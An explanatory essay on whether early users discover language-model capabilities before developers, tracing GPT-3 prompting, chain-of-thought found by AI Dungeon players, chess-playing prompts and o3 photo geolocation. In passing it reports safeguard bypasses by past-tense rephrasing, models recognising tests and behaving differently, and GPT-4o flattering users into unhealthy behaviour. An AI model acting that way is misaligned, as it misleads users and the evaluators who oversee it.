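# Can early users of a language model find its capabilities before its developers do, and what follows for how models are released

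## Elicitation, and how a model reaches its users

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large collection of examples to respond to text with text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable models and offer them to the public as chatbots, coding assistants or services that other software can call. Before releasing a model, the developer tests what it can do, partly to understand the product and partly to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon.

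Those tests miss some capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that drew comments from more than a hundred participants, notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after a model is in use. Sometimes members of the public have found one within days of a release. If users usually find capabilities before developers do, every release is partly an experiment on the public, and it makes sense for companies to start with a small release and keep the option of withdrawing the model. If developers mostly know about the capabilities already, a slow release teaches them less and needs a different justification.

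### Why someone has to look

A language model acquires its abilities during training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The developer chooses the examples and the goal of the training but does not write the abilities in directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. To learn whether a model can translate Basque or find a flaw in a web browser, someone therefore has to ask it to.

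A success proves that the model has the capability if luck or a shortcut in the test cannot explain it, but a failure proves only that this attempt failed, since a different wording, a second try or a calculator might have worked. An early user of OpenAI's GPT-3 made this point in 2020, and it still holds. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover by sampling, so a result depends on which techniques the tester happened to use. A hundred failures by skilled people are still decent evidence that a model can't do something, but they aren't proof, and the Singapore Consensus accordingly treats the worst behaviour found in a test as a lower bound on the worst possible.

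*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance one tester got from a model and the best performance anyone gets from it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model 100 programming problems and asks for each solution once, in plain words. The model solves 40. A user with early access lets the model run its code and correct its mistakes, and it solves 65. A year later, a third person finds a method with which the same model solves 80. Measured against that result, the developer's elicitation gap was 40 points and the early user's was 15. Nobody could have computed either gap on the day of release, because nobody had yet reached 80. If someone later reaches 90, both gaps will grow by 10 points.

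A model's score depends on how testers elicited it, so the score alone means little. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do, without an account of the elicitation behind it, is really a claim about one test configuration. Testers also have no natural place to stop. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for what a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort, a narrower target than the best anyone could ever get. It concedes that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much effort is enough. The gains can be large. The same paper cites 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand, who used tools, chain-of-thought prompting and other techniques to raise scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times.

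### What a tester can change

The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text that the model receives. A tester can add worked examples, break a task into parts, or use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Developers now train many models to produce such steps without being asked, so the technique probably helps less than it once did.

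A *scaffold*, which some sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold runs a program the model has written, shows the model the error message and prompts it for another version. The *inference budget* is the computing, tokens or money used to run a model on one task. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

The best scaffold can depend on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows this for one model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4, on 15 hard coding tasks. At 1,000 tokens per task, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop that fed results back to the model solved 57.8%. At 5,000 tokens, the independent answers solved 77.8% and the loop 93.3%. At 20,000 tokens, the loop solved all 15 tasks in two of three runs. Fifteen tasks is a small set, but a tester who stopped at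 1,000 tokens would have rejected the loop, even though it did better at larger budgets.

A bigger reasoning budget also doesn't help every model equally. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points from low to high, nearly all of it between medium and high, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 differed by at most 3.7 points. But flat scores are weak evidence that more reasoning can't help a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that weak gains from extra tokens reflect its own test protocol, and that other scaffolds or tools might still produce larger gains.

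*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model more than the other three methods do, and it can go beyond elicitation, since enough further training teaches a new skill instead of bringing out an old one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They also surveyed published techniques, from tool use to scaffolds, and estimated that most improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They ran no experiments of their own, and published techniques are presumably the ones that worked.

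An older experiment gives less reason to expect large gains from outsiders. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or looking up facts online. Before OpenAI's post-training, the model succeeded 5% of the time in a basic scaffold. Successive rounds of post-training raised that to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight candidate actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one. These results suggest that OpenAI had already achieved most of the available gain. METR did not consider this settled, because it had only OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service to work with and had left obvious techniques untried. Agents have also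 changed a great deal since GPT-4.

Who can change what depends on the kind of access.

| | Prompt | Scaffold | Inference budget | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Up to its own computing supply | Yes, by any method |
| Early-access user | Yes | Usually, where access is through a programming interface | Within a quota | Seldom, by agreement |
| User of a public interface | Yes, apart from the developer's hidden instructions | Yes through a programming interface; hardly at all in a chat window | Within rate limits and the user's own purse | Only where the developer sells it, by the methods it offers |
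| User of open weights | Yes | Yes | Up to the user's own hardware | Yes, by any method |

An *early-access user* here is anyone outside the developer who can use a model before it is generally available, including invited safety testers and customers. In an *open-weights* release, anyone can download the model's parameters. People who download them have nearly as much freedom with the model as the developer has, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

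### From training to general release

The developer first pre-trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months. In post-training, the developer uses further examples and rewards to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Employees may then start using the model, often long before anyone outside has heard of it, in a stage called internal deployment. Findings from this stage go out of date quickly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cautions that evidence that a model lacks a capability has to account for what later post-training or new tools might add.

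Before release, the developer and sometimes invited outsiders test the model's capabilities and safety. Outsiders tend to get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for such models considers at least 20 business days appropriate in most cases. In a few weeks or less, they write, evaluators can run existing tests and basic prompts but usually can't build a custom scaffold or reproduce the failures they find. If evaluators have more time, the developer may keep changing the model and release something rather different from what they tested.

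Selected customers or researchers get early access next, followed by general release. A staged release makes this last part gradual, opening the model to larger groups or with fewer restrictions at each stage. In practice, the phases overlap, some developers skip early access, and post-training continues after general release.

### What each side brings

Even when each user has only a tiny chance of stumbling on a capability, a million of them together may be nearly certain to find it. Users also have expertise that no company employs in full, because they include beekeepers, patent lawyers, and people who have spent twenty years on one branch of number theory. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes this point about models that outsiders can keep improving, where a developer would need a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community and probably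 couldn't find one. Users also bring real tasks, which test designers don't fully foresee. Some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, according to the Singapore Consensus, but a user with an actual tax return to file gives the model no sign that it is being tested.

The developer has different advantages. It holds the weights, so it can fine-tune the model freely and inspect its internals. It can run versions without refusals, known as helpful-only models, while a member of the public who gets a refusal or a filtered answer may never learn what the model could have done. It has more computing power than almost any user. It also knows what was in the training data, and Charnock and colleagues observe that a tester can use this knowledge to infer what the model may have learned. It has also had the model for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that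 leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so their staff may have seen a new capability in an internal model before users see it in a later release.

A company may have these advantages and not use them. According to the same report, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

### Three meanings of "faster"

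"Users found it faster" can mean that they needed less time after first getting access, that they needed less work per discovery, or that they found the capability before the developer knew of it. One of these can be true without the others. Suppose 20 employees use a new model full-time and notice after four months, or roughly 13,000 hours of work, that it can identify the author of an anonymous text. The company doesn't publish the finding. By the second day after release, a million people have each spent an hour with the model, and one of them notices the same thing. Users took two days instead of four months, but they needed almost eighty times as many hours of use. Everyone outside the company would think users found the capability first, even though the company already knew of it.

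The last confusion is the hardest to clear up because outsiders can usually date only the publication of a finding. Developers know how their models did in internal evaluations, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this information stays undisclosed. A company's silence about a capability is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know about it.

A *safeguard bypass*, which gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, doesn't necessarily show that users found a capability before the developer did. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to bypass safeguards, but the developer may have measured the underlying capability months earlier in a helpful-only version and built the safeguard for that reason. The Singapore Consensus illustrates its remark about unexpected discoveries after deployment with a competition that found over 60,000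 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems. This is striking evidence about guardrails but little evidence of unknown capabilities.

A change in a model's behaviour is different from the discovery of a new capability. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch that GPT-4o had become excessively flattering, to the point of affirming unhealthy behaviour in some users. This was a serious miss, but it concerned the model's tendency to flatter users, and nobody had doubted that it was able to.

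It helps to ask five questions about any claimed discovery. Who made it, and what kind of access did they have? How soon after getting access did they make it? Did they use a prompt, a scaffold, a larger budget or fine-tuning, or were they lucky? How large was the gain on the same model and the same tasks, since a comparison with an older model mixes elicitation with progress in training? And did the developer already know? Dated test reports or statements by staff sometimes show whether it did, but quite often nothing public does.

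## GPT-3 in 2020: what beta users found

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected outsiders use it from June. By mid-July some of them had got it to write web pages and to work through sums that it usually got wrong when it had to answer immediately. OpenAI had already published a long list of test scores, so some of what users found can be compared with what the company had reported.

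The scores are in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020). Researchers at the time usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. Brown and colleagues tested whether a very large model, with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from its prompt alone. For addition, they wrote out some solved sums, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" followed by 124, and then a new sum without its answer. The model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. They called this few-shot prompting when the prompt held several solved examples, usually 10 to 100, one-shot when it held one, and zero-shot when it held only a description of the task.

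"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reports results on more than two dozen datasets. Scores generally rose with the size of the model and the number of examples in the prompt. On some tasks GPT-3 matched systems fine-tuned for those tasks. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions, but only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

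Users soon had reason to think GPT-3 might be able to multiply and to tell two senses of a word apart, although a reader could easily have concluded that it could do neither.

### Prompts and web pages

Beta users could write any prompt and change a few settings, such as how random the choice of each word was. OpenAI didn't yet offer fine-tuning, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) noted in June, so users had to rely on prompts and repeated attempts.

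In July the programmer Sharif Shameem showed that GPT-3 could write code for a web page from a plain description. He asked, for example, for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. According to Gwern, the code often worked as written or after minor fixes. Other users got GPT-3 to turn English descriptions into patterns for searching text, or to give a web address as the source for each answer.

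Gwern spent much of the summer on poems and parodies, and his advice on prompts came out of that work. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so he suggested imagining that a person had already written the desired text and then supplying its opening. When asked for a literary parody, GPT-3 tended to drift into book reviews. When he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody, GPT-3 finished it and went on to produce more. To get a simple summary of a passage, he introduced it by writing that his second grader had asked what it meant.

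Some obstacles came mostly from how GPT-3 reads text, rather than from how prompts were worded. It reads in chunks of characters, which can split a long number in odd places. Gwern reports that adding commas to numbers improved GPT-3's arithmetic enormously, though he gives no figure.

On 17 July 2020 Gwern summed up the lesson on Twitter: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. A prompt can also succeed by luck, especially when a question has only two possible answers, since some of ten prompts will then be right by chance. Gwern's notes also include a failure that he couldn't fix by changing the prompt. He tested whether GPT-3 could learn parity, roughly whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones, and it put almost equal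 probability on the two answers however many examples he added.

### Sums in AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. In the summer of 2020, its maker, Latitude, offered a version called Dragon that was built on GPT-3. Players could put any character into the story, and some started asking the characters to do arithmetic.

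GPT-3 mostly failed at multiplication when it had to answer immediately. According to Gwern, players and beta users discovered in July 2020 that it could often solve such problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step. The best-known character was Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese series of novels and cartoons. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists archived posts about her from the video-game section of the anonymous message board 4chan, and a screenshot of a similar calculation done with a visual novel character. It gives only the year, 2020, for the anonymous posts. Two posts by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid are dated 17 July, about five weeks after the beta opened, and one describes getting GPT-3 to try candidate answers and check each in turn.

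If a prompt ends with "34 × 27 =", GPT-3 has to start writing 918 immediately. It does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the leading 9 depends on multiplications and a carry that it has had no chance to write down. It may well produce a plausible wrong answer, such as 898. If GPT-3 is instead writing as a character who explains her work, she would write that 34 × 20 is 680, that 34 × 7 is 238, and that 680 + 238 makes 918. Each line is a much easier problem, and once GPT-3 has written a line, it can read it as part of the text it is continuing.

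A rough estimate shows how much this could help. Suppose GPT-3 got each of the two smaller products right 95% of the time (an assumed rate) and the final addition right 80% of the time (the rate in OpenAI's test). If the errors were independent, it would solve about 72% of such problems, compared with the 29.2% that Brown and colleagues measured when it answered directly.

The players weren't measuring anything of this kind. They would take a screenshot when a wolf goddess character multiplied correctly, but they probably didn't record the failures. Good prompts could also be hard to find. *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (Robertson, 2020) describes a dialogue that led GPT-3 through a problem in steps. In the discussion below the post, someone admitted that finding the right prompts "was not trivial" and that they had almost given up several times.

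Latitude's own staff came closer to a test. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* (Latitude, 2021) reports that in the summer of 2020 one of the company's researchers returned to Word in Context and to a second test, of whether one statement follows from or contradicts another. In each example in the prompt, the researcher inserted a line between the input and the answer that explained the answer. GPT-3 then wrote a reason before answering and did better than chance. The post has no scores, but Gwern's directory lists a 2020 write-up by someone named Brockman whose title gives 69% on Word in Context. This is one of the better-supported findings of that summer, because OpenAI had published a score on the same task. However, the 69% comes from the benchmark's development set, which people use to tune their methods, and a prompt tuned on a set of questions tends to score a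 little higher on them than it would on new ones.

### From a forum trick to a measured method

Researchers took more than a year to publish experiments on the trick. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". One task was to evaluate a polynomial, such as 3x² − 5x + 2, for a given x. The scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% with a few examples in the prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% with fine-tuning.

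In January 2022, Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gave the method its usual name. They wrote prompts containing eight word problems, each solved with the reasoning spelled out. These prompts raised the score of a version of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI had released the year before. Google's PaLM, a larger model added in a later version of the paper, went from 17.9% to 56.9%. Smaller models gained little or did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. This may explain why nobody had found the method earlier, since hardly anyone outside a few companies had a model large enough for it to work before GPT-3.

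Four months later, Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

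They also compared different added sentences on MultiArith. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%. They credited that wording to Reynolds and McDonell, two GPT-3 users who had written up their prompting methods in 2021. "It's a beautiful day" scored 13.1%, which was lower than adding no sentence. So the gain depended on what the added sentence said, and a wording from the user community did nearly as well as the best one the researchers tried.

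These experiments measured how often the method works and on which models, which the forum posts had not done. But the GPT-3 results in both papers come from a later version than the one players used in July 2020. OpenAI had further trained the later version to follow instructions, so the gain on the original model may have been different.

In an April 2026 article for The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*, the journalist Alex Reisner credited the players and argued that the AI industry is just copying their method. There is a good case for crediting the players, but the claim of copying goes too far. Gwern, who has championed the players' claim for years, writes that several academic groups "rediscovered" the method, which isn't the same as copying it. The general idea is also older than GPT-3. Gwern's directory includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues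 on solving algebra problems by generating a written rationale. The new discovery in 2020 seems to have been that a general-purpose model could do this when a user merely asked in the right way.

Models specially trained to reason in steps were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). That training has since closed this particular gap, though it may not have closed elicitation gaps in general.

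### A translation test, run again

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) re-ran one task from the GPT-3 paper, French-to-English translation, with their own prompts. They say that time and money limited them to this one example. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

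Their first prompt, the "simple colon", had the word "French", a colon and the French sentence on one line, then "English" and a colon on the next. The second introduced the sentence as a French phrase and included the words "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They used two of the smaller models in OpenAI's interface, Babbage and Curie. OpenAI hadn't published the models' sizes, but they took them to be the versions with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 paper.

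| Prompt | Solved examples in the prompt | Babbage (6.7 billion) | Curie (13 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, OpenAI's published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's prompt, re-run by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
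| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Without examples, both new prompts easily beat OpenAI's. On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3, against 22.4 in OpenAI's paper and 18.7 in the re-run. Adding one solved example to it lowered the score to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell found from the output that GPT-3 had treated the example as the start of a story and carried the example's meaning into the next translation. They concluded that examples often show the model which task it faces rather than teach it something new, and that OpenAI had significantly underestimated what GPT-3 could do without them.

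That conclusion holds for prompts without examples, at least on this task. But OpenAI's best published score on Curie was 38.3, with 64 examples, and nothing Reynolds and McDonell tried reached it. They couldn't re-run the 64-example test because of limits in the interface. Their re-run with one example scored 24.1, well below OpenAI's 31.4, possibly because OpenAI had changed its service or used settings that it didn't publish. On French, then, OpenAI still had the smaller elicitation gap, but the two users had found a way to get most of the same performance with far fewer examples.

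The gap in OpenAI's zero-shot scores probably arose because Brown and colleagues wanted to compare models of several sizes across many tasks, and a uniform set of prompts makes sense for that. Gwern observes that researchers don't have time to repair each prompt by hand for dozens of benchmarks. A user with only one task can spend a weekend improving its prompt.

### Were users first?

OpenAI seems to have known that GPT-3 could write code before Shameem demonstrated it with web code. Gwern lists code completion among the examples on the beta's original home page, along with a tool that turned English into computer commands. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek, Jun and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, reports that OpenAI's early investigation of GPT-3 had shown it could write simple programs from descriptions. Shameem's demonstrations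 were still news to nearly everyone else, and he may have been the first to try using GPT-3 for web code.

The same paper shows that a model can look impressive in demonstrations and still do poorly when its ability is measured. Chen and colleagues gave 164 short programming problems to GPT-3 and ran its answers against tests. With one attempt per problem, it solved none. Someone who had watched only the videos of July 2020 would probably have expected it to solve some. Gwern's rule applies here too, since GPT-3 might have solved a few with a better prompt.

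The players have a stronger claim to have been first with worked sums, although it is hard to tell which model they were using. Nick Walton (2020), the creator of AI Dungeon, explained on 2 August 2020 that GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor, wrote the first passage after a player's custom prompt. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. It had also fine-tuned the model on text adventures and gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. Walton called the game a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general.

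The game's first reply came from a different model, so a player who judged GPT-3 by that reply was judging the wrong one. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two well-known critics of language models, used the game to look for questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer. Gwern reports that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half. Some of that improvement could be luck, since questions chosen because they failed once will usually go better on a second attempt. The change of model matters less for the worked sums, because everything after the first passage came from the game's version of GPT-3. That version's training on adventure stories might have made it more likely to play a character who explains things, but beta users also got worked solutions from the ordinary GPT-3.

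It is uncertain whether anyone at OpenAI had tried prompting GPT-3 to work step by step before July 2020. The arithmetic tests in the GPT-3 paper asked for the answer directly, and Brown and colleagues had good reason to report any method that made multiplication work. This suggests that they didn't have one when they wrote the paper, but their colleagues may have tried it in the weeks before the beta. On the public record, users were first by well over a year.

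Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI when GPT-3 came out and now heads Anthropic, has said that a model must reach a million people before anyone discovers some of the things it can do. The remark is telling because he has run tests on the developer's side, but the figure is an impression rather than a count. GPT-3 fits his claim only loosely. AI Dungeon had passed a million players by February 2020, but the game still ran on GPT-2 then, and the GPT-3 version was for paying subscribers. Gwern and Shameem made their discoveries in an invitation-only beta. The variety of things users wanted from the model probably mattered more than the number of users.

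Researchers at Anthropic made a more careful version of the argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). As developers add parameters, data and computation, a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast. Particular abilities may not follow that curve. In OpenAI's own results for three-digit addition, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the full GPT-3 got 80%. A developer can therefore predict the next model's average performance quite precisely without knowing what it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues add that because people can ask such a model to do almost anything, some abilities, including harmful ones, may go unnoticed until after release.

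Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on single digits looks sudden. With partial credit, the curve for GPT-3's arithmetic becomes much smoother. A developer who already knows which ability to track can therefore avoid some surprises, but this helps less with an ability that nobody has thought to test. The addition example is also weak evidence about users, because people at OpenAI discovered the jump to 80% by running the test. The same model could also do multiplication with written steps at the time, but OpenAI's multiplication test gave 29.2%.

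## Chess, photographs and anonymous text: skills found by single users

Since GPT-3, individual users have kept finding skills that developers hadn't advertised, and three of these finds drew wide attention. In 2023 a user got an OpenAI model to play good chess. In 2025 users showed that another OpenAI model could work out where an ordinary photograph was taken. In 2026 a journalist found that an Anthropic model could name her as the author of her unpublished drafts. There is good evidence that OpenAI already knew about the chess skill. It probably knew in general terms that its model could locate photographs. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic knew that its model could identify authors.

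### Chess

In early September 2023 Grant Slatton tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4. He gave it long instructions, descriptions of the board and chain-of-thought prompts, but it lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead, and he posted the failure on Twitter. On Monday, 18 September, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of replying in a chat (Carlini, 2023, *Playing chess with large language models*). Late that day Slatton reported that the new model played at a rating of about 1800.

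The rating is on the Elo scale, where a good club player has about 1800 points and a grandmaster 2500 or more. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent over a series of games.

Slatton had changed the prompt along with the model. Portable Game Notation, the usual format for recording chess games, begins with a few lines about the event and the players and then lists the moves. His prompt, in a style he credited to another user, imitated the record of a grandmaster game that broke off partway. A short prompt of this kind looks like this:

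```
[White "Carlsen, Magnus"]
[Black "Nepomniachtchi, Ian"]
[Result "1-0"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
```

The model adds White's third move, and the user adds the opponent's reply and sends the longer text back to the model. In the thread, which Gwern has archived, another user advised Slatton to drop the board descriptions and requests for reasoning he had tried on GPT-4 and to use little more than a list of moves.

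Other users soon reproduced the result. One had the model play 150 games against the chess engine Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. Mathieu Acher, a professor of computer science, then spent about $100 on a more systematic test, which he describes in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He had several OpenAI models play against Stockfish at reduced strength. The ratings below count any game with an illegal move as a loss.

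| Model | Kind | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | None (it lost both of its legal games) |

Some of the games used a setting that makes the model's choices more random, which lowered its rating. Without that setting, Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at 1750, give or take 50.

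Only 0.3% of that model's moves were illegal, but its games averaged about 50 moves, and one illegal move was enough to spoil a game. In 49 of the 70 spoiled games, the illegal move was "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model was nearly always playing Black in those games, usually in a position that Stockfish also evaluated as lost, so it had in effect resigned. Acher counted only eight ordinary illegal moves, such as moving a piece that was shielding its own king.

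He also began 73 games with ten random moves to avoid positions the model might have memorised, and it made an illegal move in only two of them. The grandmasters' names in the prompt made little difference to its rating, which was 1752 with a different tournament and scrambled names, compared with 1742 for the original prompt.

Slatton thought that training a model to chat had made it worse at chess, and Acher tended to agree. But one of Acher's results suggests this can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-003, an older completion model, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games.

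The other likely cause is the training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023) used chess puzzles to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. According to its appendix, GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games in Portable Game Notation, but only games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024) thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by then. He also describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which a model played much better when the prompt included three worked examples. Having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one also helped. So at least part of chat models' weakness at chess came from how they were prompted.

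The appendix also bears on whether OpenAI knew. Somebody there had chosen which chess games to include in the pre-training data, and the researchers turned each puzzle into a list of moves to match the format of that data, so they knew the trick that made Slatton's prompt work. The paper describes GPT-4 and doesn't mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though the two may well have shared the data. It also came out three months after Slatton's thread, so by itself it can't show who was first. But before the thread, Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, had put GPT-4's rating at around 1800 and said he didn't think anyone had published it. Slatton wrote that he now believed the claim.

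Slatton's discovery was therefore new to the public but probably not to OpenAI. It took him less than a day once he had a suitable model. Before that, most outsiders had only chat models and older completion models, and no prompt that Slatton tried on GPT-4 had made it play at close to an 1800 rating.

Later models haven't improved on this skill as one might expect. In August 2025, Acher led both versions of GPT-5 into an illegal move with a sequence of four moves (*GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*). *ChessBench*, a note from July 2026, rates the best model it tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. Claude Opus chose a legal move 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. The note's byline is "Claude.ai", Anthropic's chatbot, so its figures deserve some caution, and ratings from different tests don't compare exactly. Still, the 600-point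 gap between Gemini and the 2023 model is large, and it would make sense if the older model's skill came from a particular set of games rather than from general ability.

### Photographs

OpenAI released o3, a model that can reason about images, in April 2025. On 17 April, TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) described users who were already giving it photographs and asking for the location. In the best-known example, later that month, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach showing little but sand, surf and a kite, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

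Some people suspected that o3 was reading location data hidden in the image files. Scott Alexander tested this in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* by taking screenshots of the pictures, mirroring them and saving them again to remove such data. From a picture of a flag among bare rocks, o3 correctly guessed a spot near Gorak Shep in Nepal. It identified the correct region of Texas and New Mexico from a picture of a featureless plain, but its more specific guess was about 110 miles off. It failed to locate a dorm room and a close-up of a lawn, and it guessed that his old house, which was in Michigan, was in Minnesota.

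His readers had mixed results too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes one reader's test of o3 on ten photographs. Four guesses were within about 3 km, but three were more than 3,000 km off. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist sites, which probably appear in many of its training photographs.

The best comparison with a skilled person comes from Sam Patterson, a Master I player, one rank below the top division, of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street-level images. Over five rounds o3 beat him by 23,179 points to 22,054, according to HackSignal's *AI Triumphs Over GeoGuessr Master in Landmark Visual Analysis Challenge*. Willison notes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 made the better guess in only two of the five. When Patterson planted false GPS coordinates in an image, o3 flagged the mismatch between the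 Andean scene and the coordinates, which were in suburban Bangkok. o3 also searched the web in two rounds, so its score didn't depend only on the images.

In *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Hasnain (2025) quotes Patterson, who concluded after about 20 rounds that o3 was at his own level or better. However, o3 often took more than four minutes, while he usually took less than two. Alexander thought the five images were too easy to separate good players, since about half showed place-name signs. He also objected that Patterson hadn't used Piper's special prompt.

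Piper had built up that prompt by asking o3, whenever it guessed wrong, how it could have avoided the mistake, and adding the answer. The prompt grew to more than a thousand words, including instructions to examine street lights and measure shadows, and she believed it helped a lot. *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (Goedecke, 2026) tested it on 200 photographs from public collections.

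| Model and prompt | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, basic prompt | 83 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, basic prompt | 163 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, basic prompt | 157 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 |

The long prompt's slightly worse result could be chance, but a prompt that helped a lot should have shown some benefit on 200 photographs. Some of the photographs may have been in the training data, though this would affect both prompts equally. Goedecke thinks o3 was already good at the task, so anyone who tried the long prompt saw good answers and credited the prompt. Two newer models in the table did worse than o3. As with chess, a skill that users find in one model may be weaker in its successors.

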